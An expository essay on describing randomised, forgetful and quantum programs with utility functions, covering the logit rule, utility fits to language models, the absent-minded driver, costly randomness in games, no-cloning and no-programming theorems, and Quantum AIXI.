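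A program that draws its utility function at random behaves differently depending on when it draws. Suppose it prefers courier A with probability 0.7 and courier B with probability 0.3, and pays a cent to switch to whichever it currently prefers. If it draws again for each offer, it switches on average at 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of offers, so someone who keeps offering swaps collects about 42 cents per hundred offers. If it draws once and keeps the result, it pays at most one cent. Both programs are equally likely to choose A first, but only the second has a utility function in the ordinary sense while it runs.

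### The logit rule

The *logit rule* is a more specific model. It gives each option a fixed utility and turns the utilities into probabilities:

P(left) = exp(U(left)) / [exp(U(left)) + exp(U(right))]

For our program, the odds of left against right are 0.7 to 0.3, or 2.33 to 1. The rule makes the odds equal to exp(U(left) − U(right)), so the difference in utility is ln 2.33, or about 0.85. We can set U(right) to 0 and U(left) to 0.85. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) starts from this two-option form, the Bradley–Terry model.

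In the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, multiplying all the utilities by 50 changes nothing, but here doubling them squares the odds, so the program goes left 84% of the time instead of 70%. Some versions of the rule divide the utilities by a temperature. Halving it has the same effect as doubling the utilities, so choices alone can't show which of the two has changed. Language models use the same formula to pick tokens, which is where their temperature setting comes from. Their scores determine how likely the model is to pick each token as a continuation of the text, and the formula doesn't make them utilities of outcomes in the world.

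The logit rule makes testable predictions. If the program also prefers right to straight ahead with probability 0.7, the rule multiplies the odds and predicts that it prefers left to straight ahead with probability 0.84. The rule also keeps the ratio between two options the same when a third appears, which is often unrealistic. If someone builds a second right-hand road identical to the first, the odds become 7 to 3 to 3, so the rule predicts that the program will go left only 54% of the time. A program that chooses between left and right before it looks at the individual roads would still go left 70% of the time.

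Under the logit rule, going left with probability 0.7 maximises the sum of expected utility and *entropy*, which measures how unpredictable a choice is. Entropy is 0 for a certain choice and about 0.69, in the units that match the formula, for a fair coin. Going left with probability 0.7 gives an expected utility of 0.59 and an entropy of 0.61, for a total of 1.20, while always going left gives 0.85 + 0 = 0.85. Entropy is a property of the policy, not of any outcome, so a program that maximises this total isn't an expected-utility maximiser. The measure of goal-directedness by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues uses such policies to compare a program's actions with a candidate utility function.

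### Fitting utilities to language models

The best-known attempt to find utility functions in language models uses a close relative of the logit rule. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed each of 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times at temperature 1, and they presented each pair in both orders. Because there are 124,750 possible pairs, they used a procedure to choose the ones likely to be most informative.

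They assumed that each outcome *x* has a utility that varies from one question to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ(*x*) and variance σ²(*x*). If the utilities of *x* and *y* vary independently, then:

P(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ( [μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √[σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)] )

Here Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. If both variances are 1, a preference of 0.7 to 0.3 corresponds to a difference of about 0.74 between the means. A computer then finds the means and variances that best fit the answers.

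The fit was better for larger models. For the largest, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes gave circular preferences, compared with the 25% that coin tosses would give. The utilities of gambles also came closer to the expected utilities of their results as models grew. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers conclude that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense.

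#### Forced choices

Much of the criticism concerns the two permitted answers. When a model has no strong preference between two options, it often picks the same letter whichever order they are in. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as expressing indifference. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into a 50–50 split between the options, and they found that utilities fitted to these averages predicted other answers better.

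In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested the finding that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries. It preferred some countries to others on a four-point scale that forced it to favour one side, but chose "No preference" in every comparison when a five-point scale included that option.

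The forced preferences may still be meaningful. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that GPT-4o may deny such preferences when asked outright, and a model could have learned to give the neutral answer because it is polite. They also found that fitted utilities stayed much the same when they changed the language, wording or labels of the questions. But the two results do show that the answer depends on which choices the model has. The forced format would be more relevant to a program that must send its only ambulance to one of two addresses, since it has no neutral option. The neutral answer may matter more for a program that writes policy advice.

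The ten-to-one figure is also a poor measure of how strong the preference is. Mazeika and colleagues fit the curve U(*N*) = *a* × ln *N* + *b* to the utility of saving *N* lives in each country. If two countries have the same *a*, an exchange rate of 10 means that their values of *b* differ by 2.3 × *a*. If all the variances are 1, the model would choose the preferred country in 95% of comparisons between equal numbers of lives when *a* = 1, but in only 56% when *a* = 0.1. A weak preference can therefore produce a large exchange rate if the model is not very sensitive to the number of lives.

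#### One ordering or several

Chawla and colleagues question whether a single set of utilities with random noise is the right description. They asked seven open-weight language models to compare 50 items in each of four areas: jokes, people to sacrifice in a traffic dilemma, the populations of cities and the half-lives of isotopes. If every item has a fixed score plus noise of the same kind, then whenever A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two frequencies. In nearly all cases, the answers broke this rule by more than sampling error could explain, even when the wording and the order of the options were held constant. In the traffic dilemma, for example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman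 over the athlete.

The test doesn't transfer directly to Mazeika and colleagues' model, which gives each outcome its own variance. Suppose A and B have means of 1 and 0.5, each with a variance of 0.01, while C has a mean of 0 and a variance of 4. Then A beats B almost every time but beats C only 69% of the time, which breaks the rule without any second ordering. But even unequal variances can't make A usually beat B, B usually beat C and C usually beat A, because A's mean would have to be higher than itself. Reliable cycles like the one in GPT-OSS 20B would therefore be evidence against both models.

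A mixture of orderings can produce such cycles. Suppose a program uses the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often. It then chooses A over B two-thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A. The mixture is still a distribution over utility functions in Block and Marschak's sense, so the program's choices pass Falmagne's test, although no single ranking with independent noise around it would fit them.

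Chawla and colleagues fitted mixtures of up to five orderings, and in most cases the mixtures predicted held-out comparisons at least as well as a single ordering did. The number of orderings varied widely. In the traffic dilemma, it was one for Gemma 4 31B and nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B. But different orderings don't necessarily reflect different values. When comparing city populations, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th-largest city in the United States, third in two orderings and 41st in the dominant one, which looks more like confusion about Denver. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't fully distinguish multiple orderings from noise that affects related comparisons together.

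Stated amounts of money raise a similar problem. If a model estimates that someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also estimate that $10 would compensate them for swapping the $30 item for the $20 one. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, applied checks of this kind to models' estimates of other people's preferences and concluded that a single utility function can't faithfully summarise those estimates.

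#### From answers to actions

A utility function that perfectly fits a model's answers might not predict its actions. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) points out that Mazeika and colleagues mostly measured *stated* preferences, by asking models to compare descriptions. It instead studies the choices models make between real tasks.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tests whether fitted utilities motivate a model. The experimenters fitted utilities to models' choices in 28 combinations of model and subject, and each fit predicted more than 85% of held-out choices. They then asked the models for entries to a supposed competition, in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Judges compared entries for outcomes the model had ranked in its top third with entries for outcomes in its bottom third. If the utilities acted as goals, the entries for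 preferred outcomes should have been better, but the paper reports a "utility-behavior gap". A utility function that fits a model's answers to questions therefore describes those answers, and whether it also describes the model's other behaviour needs a separate test.

### When a random policy is better

If a program has a correct model of its environment and can observe the environment's current state, some deterministic policy is always optimal, though a random policy may tie with it. At each step, the value of a random choice is an average of the values of the available actions, so the program loses nothing by taking the best one. The same holds for a program that can observe only part of the state, as long as it stores all its past observations and actions.

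#### Programs that forget

The argument fails for a program that can't remember where it is. In 1997 the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein described an absent-minded driver on a road with two exits. Leaving at the first exit has a utility of 0, leaving at the second has a utility of 4, and driving past both has a utility of 1. The exits look identical, and the driver can't remember whether he has already passed one.

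A deterministic driver must do the same thing at both exits. He gets 0 if he always leaves and 1 if he always continues. Suppose instead that he continues with probability *p* each time. His expected payoff is:

4 × *p* × (1 − *p*) + 1 × *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²

The expected payoff is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3, so the random driver does better than any deterministic one. The expected payoff is no longer linear in *p* because the same probability applies at two places on one journey.

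We can see what goes wrong with the earlier argument by writing the driver's choices on a tape in advance.

| Choices on the tape | Probability when *p* = 2/3 | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Exit at the first | 1/3 | 0 |
| Continue, then exit | 2/9 | 4 |
| Continue twice | 4/9 | 1 |

The average is 4/3, and one of the tapes does better than that. But the driver can't follow its plan, "continue, then exit", on purpose, because it requires different actions at two exits he can't tell apart. If he carried a tape of that plan that moved forward at each exit, its position would serve as a memory of which exit he had reached. He also needs a fresh random choice at each exit. If he tossed one coin before leaving home and followed it at both exits, he could never average more than 1.

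Piccione and Rubinstein noticed that the driver might want to change his mind on the road. When he reaches an exit, he should assign probability 0.6 to it being the first, since he reaches the first on every trip and the second on two trips out of three. If he now recalculates the best *p* for this exit and any later one, he gets 1/3 instead of 2/3. A program that could rewrite itself might install the new value, which would reduce its expected payoff, as calculated at the start of the trip, from 4/3 to 1. Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in the same year that the driver controls only the exit he is at. If he takes his behaviour at the other exit as fixed at 2/3, continuing and leaving both have an expected payoff of 1.6, so he has no reason to change.

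The discussion post *In partially observable environments, stochastic policies can be optimal* gives an example of a task that never ends. A program is in one of two states that look the same. In each state, one action loses a point and keeps the program there, while the other gains a point and moves it to the other state, where the actions have swapped roles. A program with no memory that always takes the same action soon loses a point every turn. One that chooses by tossing a fair coin breaks even on average. But a program with one bit of memory can remember its last action and alternate, so after at most one mistake it gains a point every turn.

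Limited memory does not always make randomness useful, either. In *Learning in Hidden Markov Models with Bounded Memory*, Monte and Said (2010) study a decision-maker who has to match the state of the world, high or low, using unreliable signals and only two memory states. Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover had shown that if the world never changes, the best way to update a small memory involves randomness. Monte and Said show that if the world sometimes changes, even rarely, the best symmetric rule for updating the two-state memory is deterministic. If signals are right 80% of the time and the world changes with a probability of at least 0.16 per period, following the latest signal does as well in the long run as perfect reasoning with unlimited memory.

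#### Environments that alter memory

A program with plenty of memory has the same problem if its environment can overwrite that memory. Orseau and Ring prove that in one such environment a random program does better than every deterministic one (their Theorem 3). The program can press a red or a green button. The environment records the program's second press and sets the program's memory at the third step to what it was at the second. From then on, it gives a reward of 1 whenever the program presses the button it didn't press at the second step. After each failure, the environment resets the memory to that same state.

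A deterministic program always does the same thing with the same memory, so it presses the recorded button every time and earns nothing. A program that tosses a fair coin presses the other button half the time and earns 1/2 per step on average. (The paper gives the average as 1 divided by the number of actions, which appears to be right only for two actions. With four buttons, a uniformly random press differs from the recorded one three-quarters of the time.)

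A pseudorandom generator would not help if the environment restored its seed along with the rest of the memory, because it would produce the same number again. The program needs a source of randomness that the environment can't reset. But acting at random also removes one way to detect false memories. Orseau and Ring point out that a deterministic program can sometimes prove that its memory is false by finding a remembered action that its policy would not have taken (Theorem 1). A program that gives every action a nonzero probability can never rule out a memory this way.

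#### Opponents and the cost of randomness

Random choices also help against an opponent who can predict the program. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always plays rock loses to anyone who has read its code. If both players choose each move with probability 1/3, neither can gain by changing strategy, which makes this a *Nash equilibrium*.

Halpern and Pass show in *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) that a game may no longer have an equilibrium if computation reduces a player's utility. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015) describes their demonstration, which uses rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and using a random number generator subtracts 0.01. Against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, every strategy averages 0 before this subtraction, so always playing rock averages 0 and playing at random averages −0.01.

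The same reasoning rules out every possible equilibrium. A player is willing to mix several moves only if they are equally good, and then picking one of them is better because it avoids the 0.01 penalty for randomising. So neither player would randomise. But if both play fixed moves, at least one could do better by switching to the move that beats the other's. Any penalty, however small, has this effect because it breaks the tie between mixing moves and picking one.

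*Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008) considers players who choose among random mixtures of a finite set of programs. It proves that an equilibrium exists under fairly general conditions if randomizing doesn't itself lower a player's utility. A designer who expects a program to keep playing at random should therefore check whether its utility function penalizes the time or energy used to generate random numbers.

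#### Wanting the coin toss

Some agents prefer a random choice for its own sake. In 1989 the economist Mark Machina gave the example of a mother with one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either of them, because the toss is fair. No utilities for "the first child gets it" and "the second child gets it" fit this preference, since the expected utility of the toss is the average of the two and can't be higher than both.

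Utilities can represent her preference for a toss if each outcome includes how she decided. She might give 1 to "the first child gets the treat after a fair toss" and 0.5 to "the first child gets the treat without a toss", and the same for the second child. If the losing child then asks for another toss, she has no reason to agree, because the first toss has already made the result fair. If outcomes included only who gets the treat, she would still prefer tossing to giving after the first toss, and she would toss the coin forever. A program that allocates scarce delivery slots by lottery needs to include the draw in its history for the same reason, or its utility function won't favour honouring the result.

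## Describing a program on a quantum computer

A program can also take its random choices from quantum hardware. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a *qubit*, the unit of memory in a quantum computer, can be in a *superposition* of the two, written *a*|0⟩ + *b*|1⟩. The numbers *a* and *b*, called amplitudes, can be negative or complex, and the squares of their sizes add up to 1. *Measuring* the qubit gives 0 with probability |*a*|² and 1 with probability |*b*|², which is the *Born rule*. If the result is 0, the qubit's state becomes |0⟩, and no later measurement can recover the original amplitudes. The program that goes left with probability 0.7 could prepare a new qubit at each fork, with amplitudes of about 0.84 and 0.55, and go left if it measures 0.

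### The view from outside

From the outside, a quantum program takes actions and receives observations like any other program. For each history, the Born rule gives a probability for each possible next action, so the program has a stochastic policy. This is true even if the program keeps some qubits unmeasured between steps, because its starting state and history determine the state of those qubits. *How Quantum Agents Can Change Which Strategies Are More Complex* (2025) treats agents this way, as automata with classical or quantum memory that turn a stream of inputs into a stream of outputs with certain probabilities.

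A classical computer with a random tape can reproduce these probabilities. It stores all the amplitudes, updates them as the quantum program would, and uses the tape to draw each measurement result. But *n* qubits have 2ⁿ amplitudes. At 16 bytes each, 30 qubits need about 17 gigabytes and 50 need about 18 million gigabytes. Some quantum programs have much faster classical simulations, but nobody knows a general method that avoids the exponential slowdown.

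Quantum hardware does not change the utility description of a single isolated program. Any utility function that fits a classical imitation of the program fits the original equally well, as long as the function ignores running time. The limits on describing a random program are also the same whether the randomness comes from a qubit or a die.

The imitation may also need more memory as time goes on, because amplitudes are not whole numbers and small rounding errors can add up. *An Irreducible Quantum Advantage in Aligning World Models with Reality* (2026) claims to prove that this can affect decisions. It constructs a family of worlds that an agent can model exactly with a single *qutrit*, a quantum system with three levels instead of two. An agent that plans with the qutrit model always finds the best actions. Every classical model with a fixed, finite memory either becomes unable to tell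 good actions from bad ones or keeps recommending some that are not the best. More classical memory can delay these errors but not prevent them. *Single-shot online sequence classification with unbounded quantum memory advantage* (2026) describes a classification task on which quantum memory can make the saving as large as one likes. These results concern how much an agent must store to maximise a given, ordinary utility function.

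### Giving a utility to a quantum state

Suppose a program receives utility 10 if it measures a qubit and gets 0, and no utility if it gets 1. The qubit could be in an equal superposition, with both amplitudes equal to 1/√2. Or someone could have tossed a fair coin to decide whether to prepare |0⟩ or |1⟩, and kept the result secret. In both cases the measurement gives 0 with probability 1/2, so the expected utility is 5.

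Now suppose the program first applies a *Hadamard gate*, a standard operation that turns |0⟩ into (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |1⟩ into (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. If the qubit starts in the equal superposition, there are two routes to 0, each with amplitude 1/2, and these add up to 1. The two routes to 1 have amplitudes of 1/2 and −1/2, which cancel, so the program is certain to measure 0. If the qubit came from the coin toss, it started as |0⟩ or |1⟩, and the gate turns either one into a state that gives 0 half the time.

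| | Equal superposition | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility if measured now | 5 | 5 |
| Expected utility after a Hadamard gate | 10 | 5 |

A list of outcomes with their present probabilities is therefore not enough to describe an unmeasured qubit. We need its *density matrix*, ρ. For one qubit this is a table of four numbers, with the probabilities of 0 and 1 on the diagonal. For the superposition all four numbers are 1/2, while for the coin the two off the diagonal are 0. If we put the utilities 10 and 0 on the diagonal of another matrix, U, with zeros elsewhere, the expected utility is:

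EU = Tr(ρU)

Tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries of the product of the two matrices. For both qubits it is 10 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 5. The Hadamard gate changes the first qubit's ρ to a matrix with a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, which gives 10. It leaves the second qubit's ρ unchanged, so that qubit still gets 5.

A designer can attach utility only to measured outcomes. An unmeasured qubit's value then depends entirely on what the program can still do with it. Alternatively, the designer can attach utility to the state through U, which may have nonzero entries off the diagonal. If all four entries of U are 5, the superposition has utility 10 and the coin has utility 5, even before any gate is applied. A program would get the same average utilities by applying the gate and then measuring. Every U corresponds to the average utility of some measurement in this way,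 so the two approaches agree once the designer has specified which measurement matters.

If a designer could assign utilities freely to superpositions, a program could prefer one of two situations that no measurement can tell apart. Suppose the designer gave utility 10 to |0⟩, 0 to |1⟩, and 10 to both of the states that the Hadamard gate produces from them. A qubit prepared by a secret fair coin toss between |0⟩ and |1⟩ would then have expected utility 5, and one prepared by a secret fair coin toss between the other two states would have expected utility 10. The two qubits have the same density matrix, so no measurement could show which coin toss had produced a given qubit, yet the program would give up as much as 5 units of utility to get the second instead of the first. The formula Tr(ρU) rules this out because it depends on the state only through ρ.

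### Two programs that share entanglement

Two qubits are *entangled* when their joint state can't be described by giving a separate state for each qubit. An example is (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, in which measuring either qubit gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, but the two results always match. Two programs with copies of the same random tape could also get matching results. Entanglement differs from a shared tape when each program can choose between measurements.

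The standard example is the *CHSH game*. According to *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* (2025), it is named after John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt, who described it in 1969 as an experiment rather than a game. Two programs are in separate places and cannot communicate. A referee sends each a random bit as a question, and each answers with a bit. When both questions are 1, the programs win if their answers differ; otherwise, they win if their answers match.

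Suppose each program follows a fixed rule. To win whenever at least one question is 0, the first program's answer to question 0 must equal both of the second program's answers, and its answer to question 1 must equal the second program's answer to question 0. All four answers are then the same, so the programs lose when both questions are 1. They can therefore satisfy at most three of the four conditions, and win at most 75% of the time. A shared random tape does not help, because it only selects which pair of fixed rules the programs follow.

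With an entangled pair, the programs can win about 85.4% of the time. Each measures its own qubit at an angle that depends on its question. For the state above, the chance that the two results agree is the squared cosine of the difference between the angles. The first program uses 0° for question 0 and 45° for question 1, while the second uses 22.5° and −22.5°. For three of the four pairs of questions the angles are 22.5° apart, so the answers agree with probability cos²(22.5°), or about 0.854. When both questions are 1, the angles are 67.5° apart, and the answers differ with the same probability. *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies* notes that, by Tsirelson's inequality, no quantum strategy can do better.

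Each program on its own answers 0 half the time, whatever its question and whatever the other program does, so the programs can't use the entanglement to send a message. The pair has a joint policy, which gives a probability for each pair of answers to each pair of questions, and "win = 1, lose = 0" is a sensible utility function for it. But we cannot split that policy into two local rules and a shared random tape, so the tape that was enough to describe one random program is not enough to describe the pair.

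Over 1,000 rounds, the best classical pair would win an average of 750 and the entangled pair about 854, but someone who evaluated the programs separately would find nothing in either one's record to explain the difference. A classical computer can simulate the entangled pair, but it has to bring both questions to the same place first.

### Planning with quantum states

Planning may also become harder for a program that works out its actions in advance. *Quantum POMDPs* (Barry, Barry and Aaronson, 2014) compares a standard model of planning with its quantum counterpart. In the classical model, a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the world is always in one of several hidden states. The agent chooses actions, receives observations, and tracks the probability of each state. In the quantum version, it tracks a density matrix ρ instead. Each action is an operation on the system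 with several possible results, and its reward is Tr(ρR), where R is a matrix for that action.

Barry and colleagues ask whether any policy reaches a given goal state with probability 1 in a finite number of steps. Once the system reaches the goal, it stays there. This question is *decidable* for the classical model, meaning that some algorithm always answers it correctly, but they prove that no such algorithm exists for the quantum model.

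The classical algorithm works because certainty depends only on which states are possible, not on how likely each one is. With 10 hidden states there are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possible combinations, so the number of policies to check is finite. If a classical state can be reached by two routes, its probability is the sum of two positive numbers and can't be zero. But quantum amplitudes can cancel, as they did in the Hadamard example, so whether a state is possible depends on their exact values, and the algorithm can't reduce the problem to a finite list.

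To prove that nothing else works, Barry and colleagues use a question that Eisert and co-authors had already shown to be undecidable. If a system is fed back into a measuring device after each measurement, is there some finite sequence of results that can never occur? For a device with three possible results, Barry and colleagues build a planning problem with three actions. Action 1 either changes the system as result 1 would or sends it to the goal, and actions 2 and 3 work the same way. The chance that actions 2, 1, 3 miss the goal equals the chance that the device gives results 2, 1, 3. So a plan is certain to reach the goal exactly when the matching sequence of results is impossible, and an algorithm for the planning problem would also answer the question about the device.

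*Reachability Analysis of Quantum Markov Decision Processes* (2014), written at about the same time, proves similar results for goals that are sets of states satisfying certain conditions. It also finds that, with no limit on the number of steps, the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal is uncomputable if it is below 1.

The contrast between classical and quantum planning is narrow. Barry and colleagues find that deciding whether some policy achieves at least a given expected reward is equally hard in both models. Over an unlimited period both versions are undecidable, and over a period of moderate length both belong to the same complexity class. *A Note on Quantum Markov Models* (2019) points out that even the classical question about reaching a goal is undecidable if it asks for some given probability instead of certainty. Barry and colleagues also acknowledge that their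 separation concerns goals and makes no real use of the reward function. The utility function in these goal problems is just 1 for the goal and 0 for everything else, but no algorithm can decide in every case whether a quantum program can score exactly 1.

### Rewrites when the code is classical

The effect of quantum hardware on how a program rewrites itself depends on where the program keeps its code. In a hybrid design, an ordinary computer stores the code as bits and sends instructions to a quantum coprocessor. The program can copy this code, compare two versions and restore the old one. It can also try to prove that a rewrite is an improvement, if its axioms include the rules of quantum mechanics. These proofs are about probabilities, like those of a program that tosses coins, and they run into the same Löbian obstacle.

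This covers most current research. *Reinforcement Learning for Quantum Technology* (2026) sorts studies by whether the agent and its environment are classical or quantum. In the vast majority, both are classical, and much of the review concerns classical agents that learn to control quantum systems.

A designer loses little by keeping the code classical. Vlasov, in *Classical programmability is enough for quantum circuits universality in approximate sense*, shows that ordinary bits can direct a fixed quantum device to carry out any operation to any finite precision. For example, 20 bits are enough to pick one of about a million evenly spaced angles for a simple rotation of one qubit.

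### Code that cannot be copied

Code that is itself an unknown quantum state is different, because the *no-cloning theorem* implies that it can't be copied. Suppose a machine could copy any qubit onto a blank one. It would turn |0⟩ into |00⟩ and |1⟩ into |11⟩. Quantum operations are linear, meaning that they act on each part of a superposition separately, so the machine would turn (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 into (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. These two qubits are entangled and always match when each is measured as 0 or 1, whereas two independent copies would match only half the time. So a machine that copies |0⟩ and |1⟩ correctly can't also copy their superposition.

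The theorem leaves several possibilities open, which Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, review:

- If we know a set of perfectly distinguishable states to which the qubit belongs, such as |0⟩ and |1⟩, we can copy it exactly. Ordinary computers copy bits in this way.
- For some other known sets of states, a machine can make an exact copy with a certain probability and signal whether it has succeeded. A failure destroys the original.
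- For a completely unknown qubit, a machine can always make two imperfect copies, each with a *fidelity* of 5/6. This is the probability that a copy would pass a test for being the original. With *M* copies, the fidelity of each is (2*M* + 1)/3*M*, which falls towards 2/3. A qubit chosen at random would score 1/2.

A fidelity of 5/6 per qubit would be too low to copy a program reliably. If the code consisted of 100 independent, unknown qubits and we copied them one at a time, the chance that the whole copy passed the test would be (5/6)¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 80 million.

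In *Quantum AGI*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) apply this to self-modification. A Gödel machine can read its own code, edit it and write it back, but a program encoded in an unknown quantum state can't, because reading the state would alter it. The program can change only through operations that quantum mechanics allows, perhaps controlled by classical bits outside it. Perrier and Bennett state these points as corollaries of known theorems. The points apply to code or beliefs that are unknown quantum states, but someone who has the classical recipe for preparing a state can prepare it again.

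The theorem forbids copying but not moving, so a program could swap its current code into storage, try a successor, and swap the old code back if the successor did badly. It couldn't both run tests on the old version and keep that version untouched for comparison.

### Running a program stored in qubits

Quantum code has a further limit, even if nobody wants to copy it. *Scalable programmable quantum gates and a new aspect of the additivity problem* examines how far one part of a quantum computer's memory can modify another part "in a program-like fashion", as stored code does in an ordinary machine. In 1997, Nielsen and Chuang had shown in *Programmable quantum gate arrays* that it can do so exactly only to a limited extent. They considered a fixed quantum processor that takes a program and some data, both stored in qubits. A program carries out an operation if the processor applies that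 operation to whatever data it receives. They proved what is now called the *no-programming theorem*, which states that programs for different operations must be *orthogonal*, meaning that a single measurement could tell them apart with certainty.

The proof uses the *overlap* of two states, a number that is 0 if the states are orthogonal and has size 1 if they are the same. No reversible quantum process can change the overlap. Let P and Q be programs for different operations.

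1. Run both on the same data. Beforehand, the overlap between the two situations is the overlap of P and Q.
2. Afterwards, it is the overlap of what remains of the programs multiplied by the overlap of the two results.
3. The overlap of P and Q does not depend on the data, and neither does what remains of each program. But the overlap of the results does depend on the data, because the operations differ.
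4. The two sides can be equal for all data only if what remains of the programs has an overlap of 0. The overlap of P and Q is then 0 as well.

A quantum processor needs a separate dimension in its program memory for each operation it can carry out exactly, so *n* qubits of memory can hold programs for at most 2ⁿ such operations. Even a single qubit has infinitely many possible operations, so no finite processor can carry out all of them exactly.

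The theorem also makes copying less of a problem. If a processor's exact programs are all orthogonal, a designer who knows which states they are can read and copy them like ordinary bits. *Space Complexity of Streaming Algorithms on Universal Quantum Computers* (2020) concludes that a quantum program has no advantage over a classical one here. In this model, no code is both impossible to copy and exact in its effects. A designer who wants to store more operations in the same number of qubits has to accept errors or failures.

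Nielsen and Chuang also designed a processor that can fail. To store an operation on one qubit, we apply it to one half of an entangled pair and keep the pair as the program. To run the program, we measure the data together with the other half. One of the four possible results leaves the correct output on the first half. With the other three, the data undergoes an unwanted change before the operation. The measurement shows whether the program worked. The chance of success is 1/4 for one qubit and 1/4ᵐ for *m* qubits, which for 10 qubits is less than one in a million. Running the program also uses it up, so a dispatcher with code like this would need a newly prepared program for every attempt.

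*Probabilistic implementation of universal quantum processors* describes a design by Vidal and Cirac that improves on these odds for a narrower task. It can carry out any operation from a family with one adjustable number, such as an angle, with a probability as close to 1 as we like. Vidal and Cirac also considered processors that always run but only approximate the operation. A program that used these methods to rewrite itself would have to include the chance of failure, or the size of the error, in the expected utility of every rewrite.

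### Choosing without measuring

Adlam and colleagues go further and argue that a purely quantum system, in which nothing is ever measured, can't be an agent. They require an agent to model its environment, use the model to work out the results of different actions, and reliably take the action with the highest expected utility. Modelling the environment and comparing actions both involve copying. The requirement to choose the best action would still be a problem even if the environment supplied unlimited copies.

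In one example from Adlam and colleagues, each qubit in the environment would give 0 with probability 0.75 if measured. The system's goal is to get 0, and it can either leave a qubit alone or flip it, which would lower that probability to 0.25. The system tries each action on a separate qubit and then, without measuring these two qubits, uses them to control what happens to a third. Because the controlling qubits are in superpositions, the third receives a mixture of both actions and ends up as 0 with probability 0.625. Adlam and colleagues prove that no operation of this form picks the better action for every state. They also tested four circuits on 26 states and found an average success of about 2/3, compared with 1/2 for a random state. They leave open whether another circuit could do better.

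A program that is allowed to measure can easily avoid the difficulty in the example. It can measure a few dozen copies, find that most give 0, record this as an ordinary number and leave the next qubit alone, which gives 0.75. Adlam and colleagues accept this and conclude that agency needs substantial classical resources. They also show that the difficulty disappears if the agent knows in advance which set of distinguishable states its environment uses.

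The result therefore does not apply to quantum computers that run under classical control. It also depends on a demanding definition of an agent, which concerns how a system reaches its choices. A program can score well on a utility function that it never represents or calculates, as Orseau and Ring showed with their cellular automaton, so the behaviour of a purely quantum system might still fit a utility function.

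### An automaton that measures itself

Reading an unknown quantum program usually disturbs it, but in one respect a quantum system can record more about itself than any outside observer can. The physicist and philosopher David Albert described such a case in a 1983 paper on quantum-mechanical automata. We can illustrate his idea with a single qubit in an equal superposition and an automaton whose measurements are ordinary quantum interactions.

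1. The automaton reads the qubit and notes the result in its memory. From outside, the qubit and the memory are now in one entangled state, an equal superposition of "the qubit is 0 and the note says 0" and "the qubit is 1 and the note says 1".
2. The automaton then tests whether the qubit and its own first note are together in exactly that state. The answer is certain to be yes, so the test disturbs nothing. It writes "yes" in another part of its memory.
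3. It now has a correct note of the qubit's value and a correct note about the joint state.

An outside observer can't predict both quantities accurately, because reading the first note leaves the qubit and the memory at either 0 or 1, and the test in step 2 would then give "yes" only half the time. *The Gödelizing Quantum-Mechanical Automata* explains that the automaton can predict both only because it has measured something about itself.

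Two of a self-modifying program's statements about itself could therefore each pass an inspector's check, even though nobody could check both on the same run. The example assumes that the first measurement leaves the superposition intact, as it would on a many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics. If writing the first note had settled the qubit's value, the test would fail half the time for the automaton too.

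*The Gödelizing Quantum-Mechanical Automata* also compares the automaton to a mathematician who can grasp a true statement that a formal system can't prove. That comparison seems weak, because a classical computer can simulate any quantum computer, however slowly, so a quantum program can't list any theorems that an ordinary program couldn't. A program would not get past the Löbian obstacle by measuring itself.

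### A quantum version of AIXI

*Quantum AIXI* (Perrier, 2025) attempts to define an ideal quantum agent by adapting AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent. It replaces AIXI's computable environments with ones that a quantum computer could generate. Each environment has a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is roughly the length of the shortest program that approximates it on a universal quantum computer. The agent can apply a quantum operation to its environment or measure it. Its observations are the measurement results, and its rewards are ordinary numbers calculated from those results and the agent's previous state. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected discounted reward, averaged over all the environments by weight.

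These definitions show that the usual formula for expected utility can be written down for a quantum agent, but they don't show that the agent would do well. If every environment behaves classically and the agent makes only matching measurements, the definitions reduce to ordinary AIXI.

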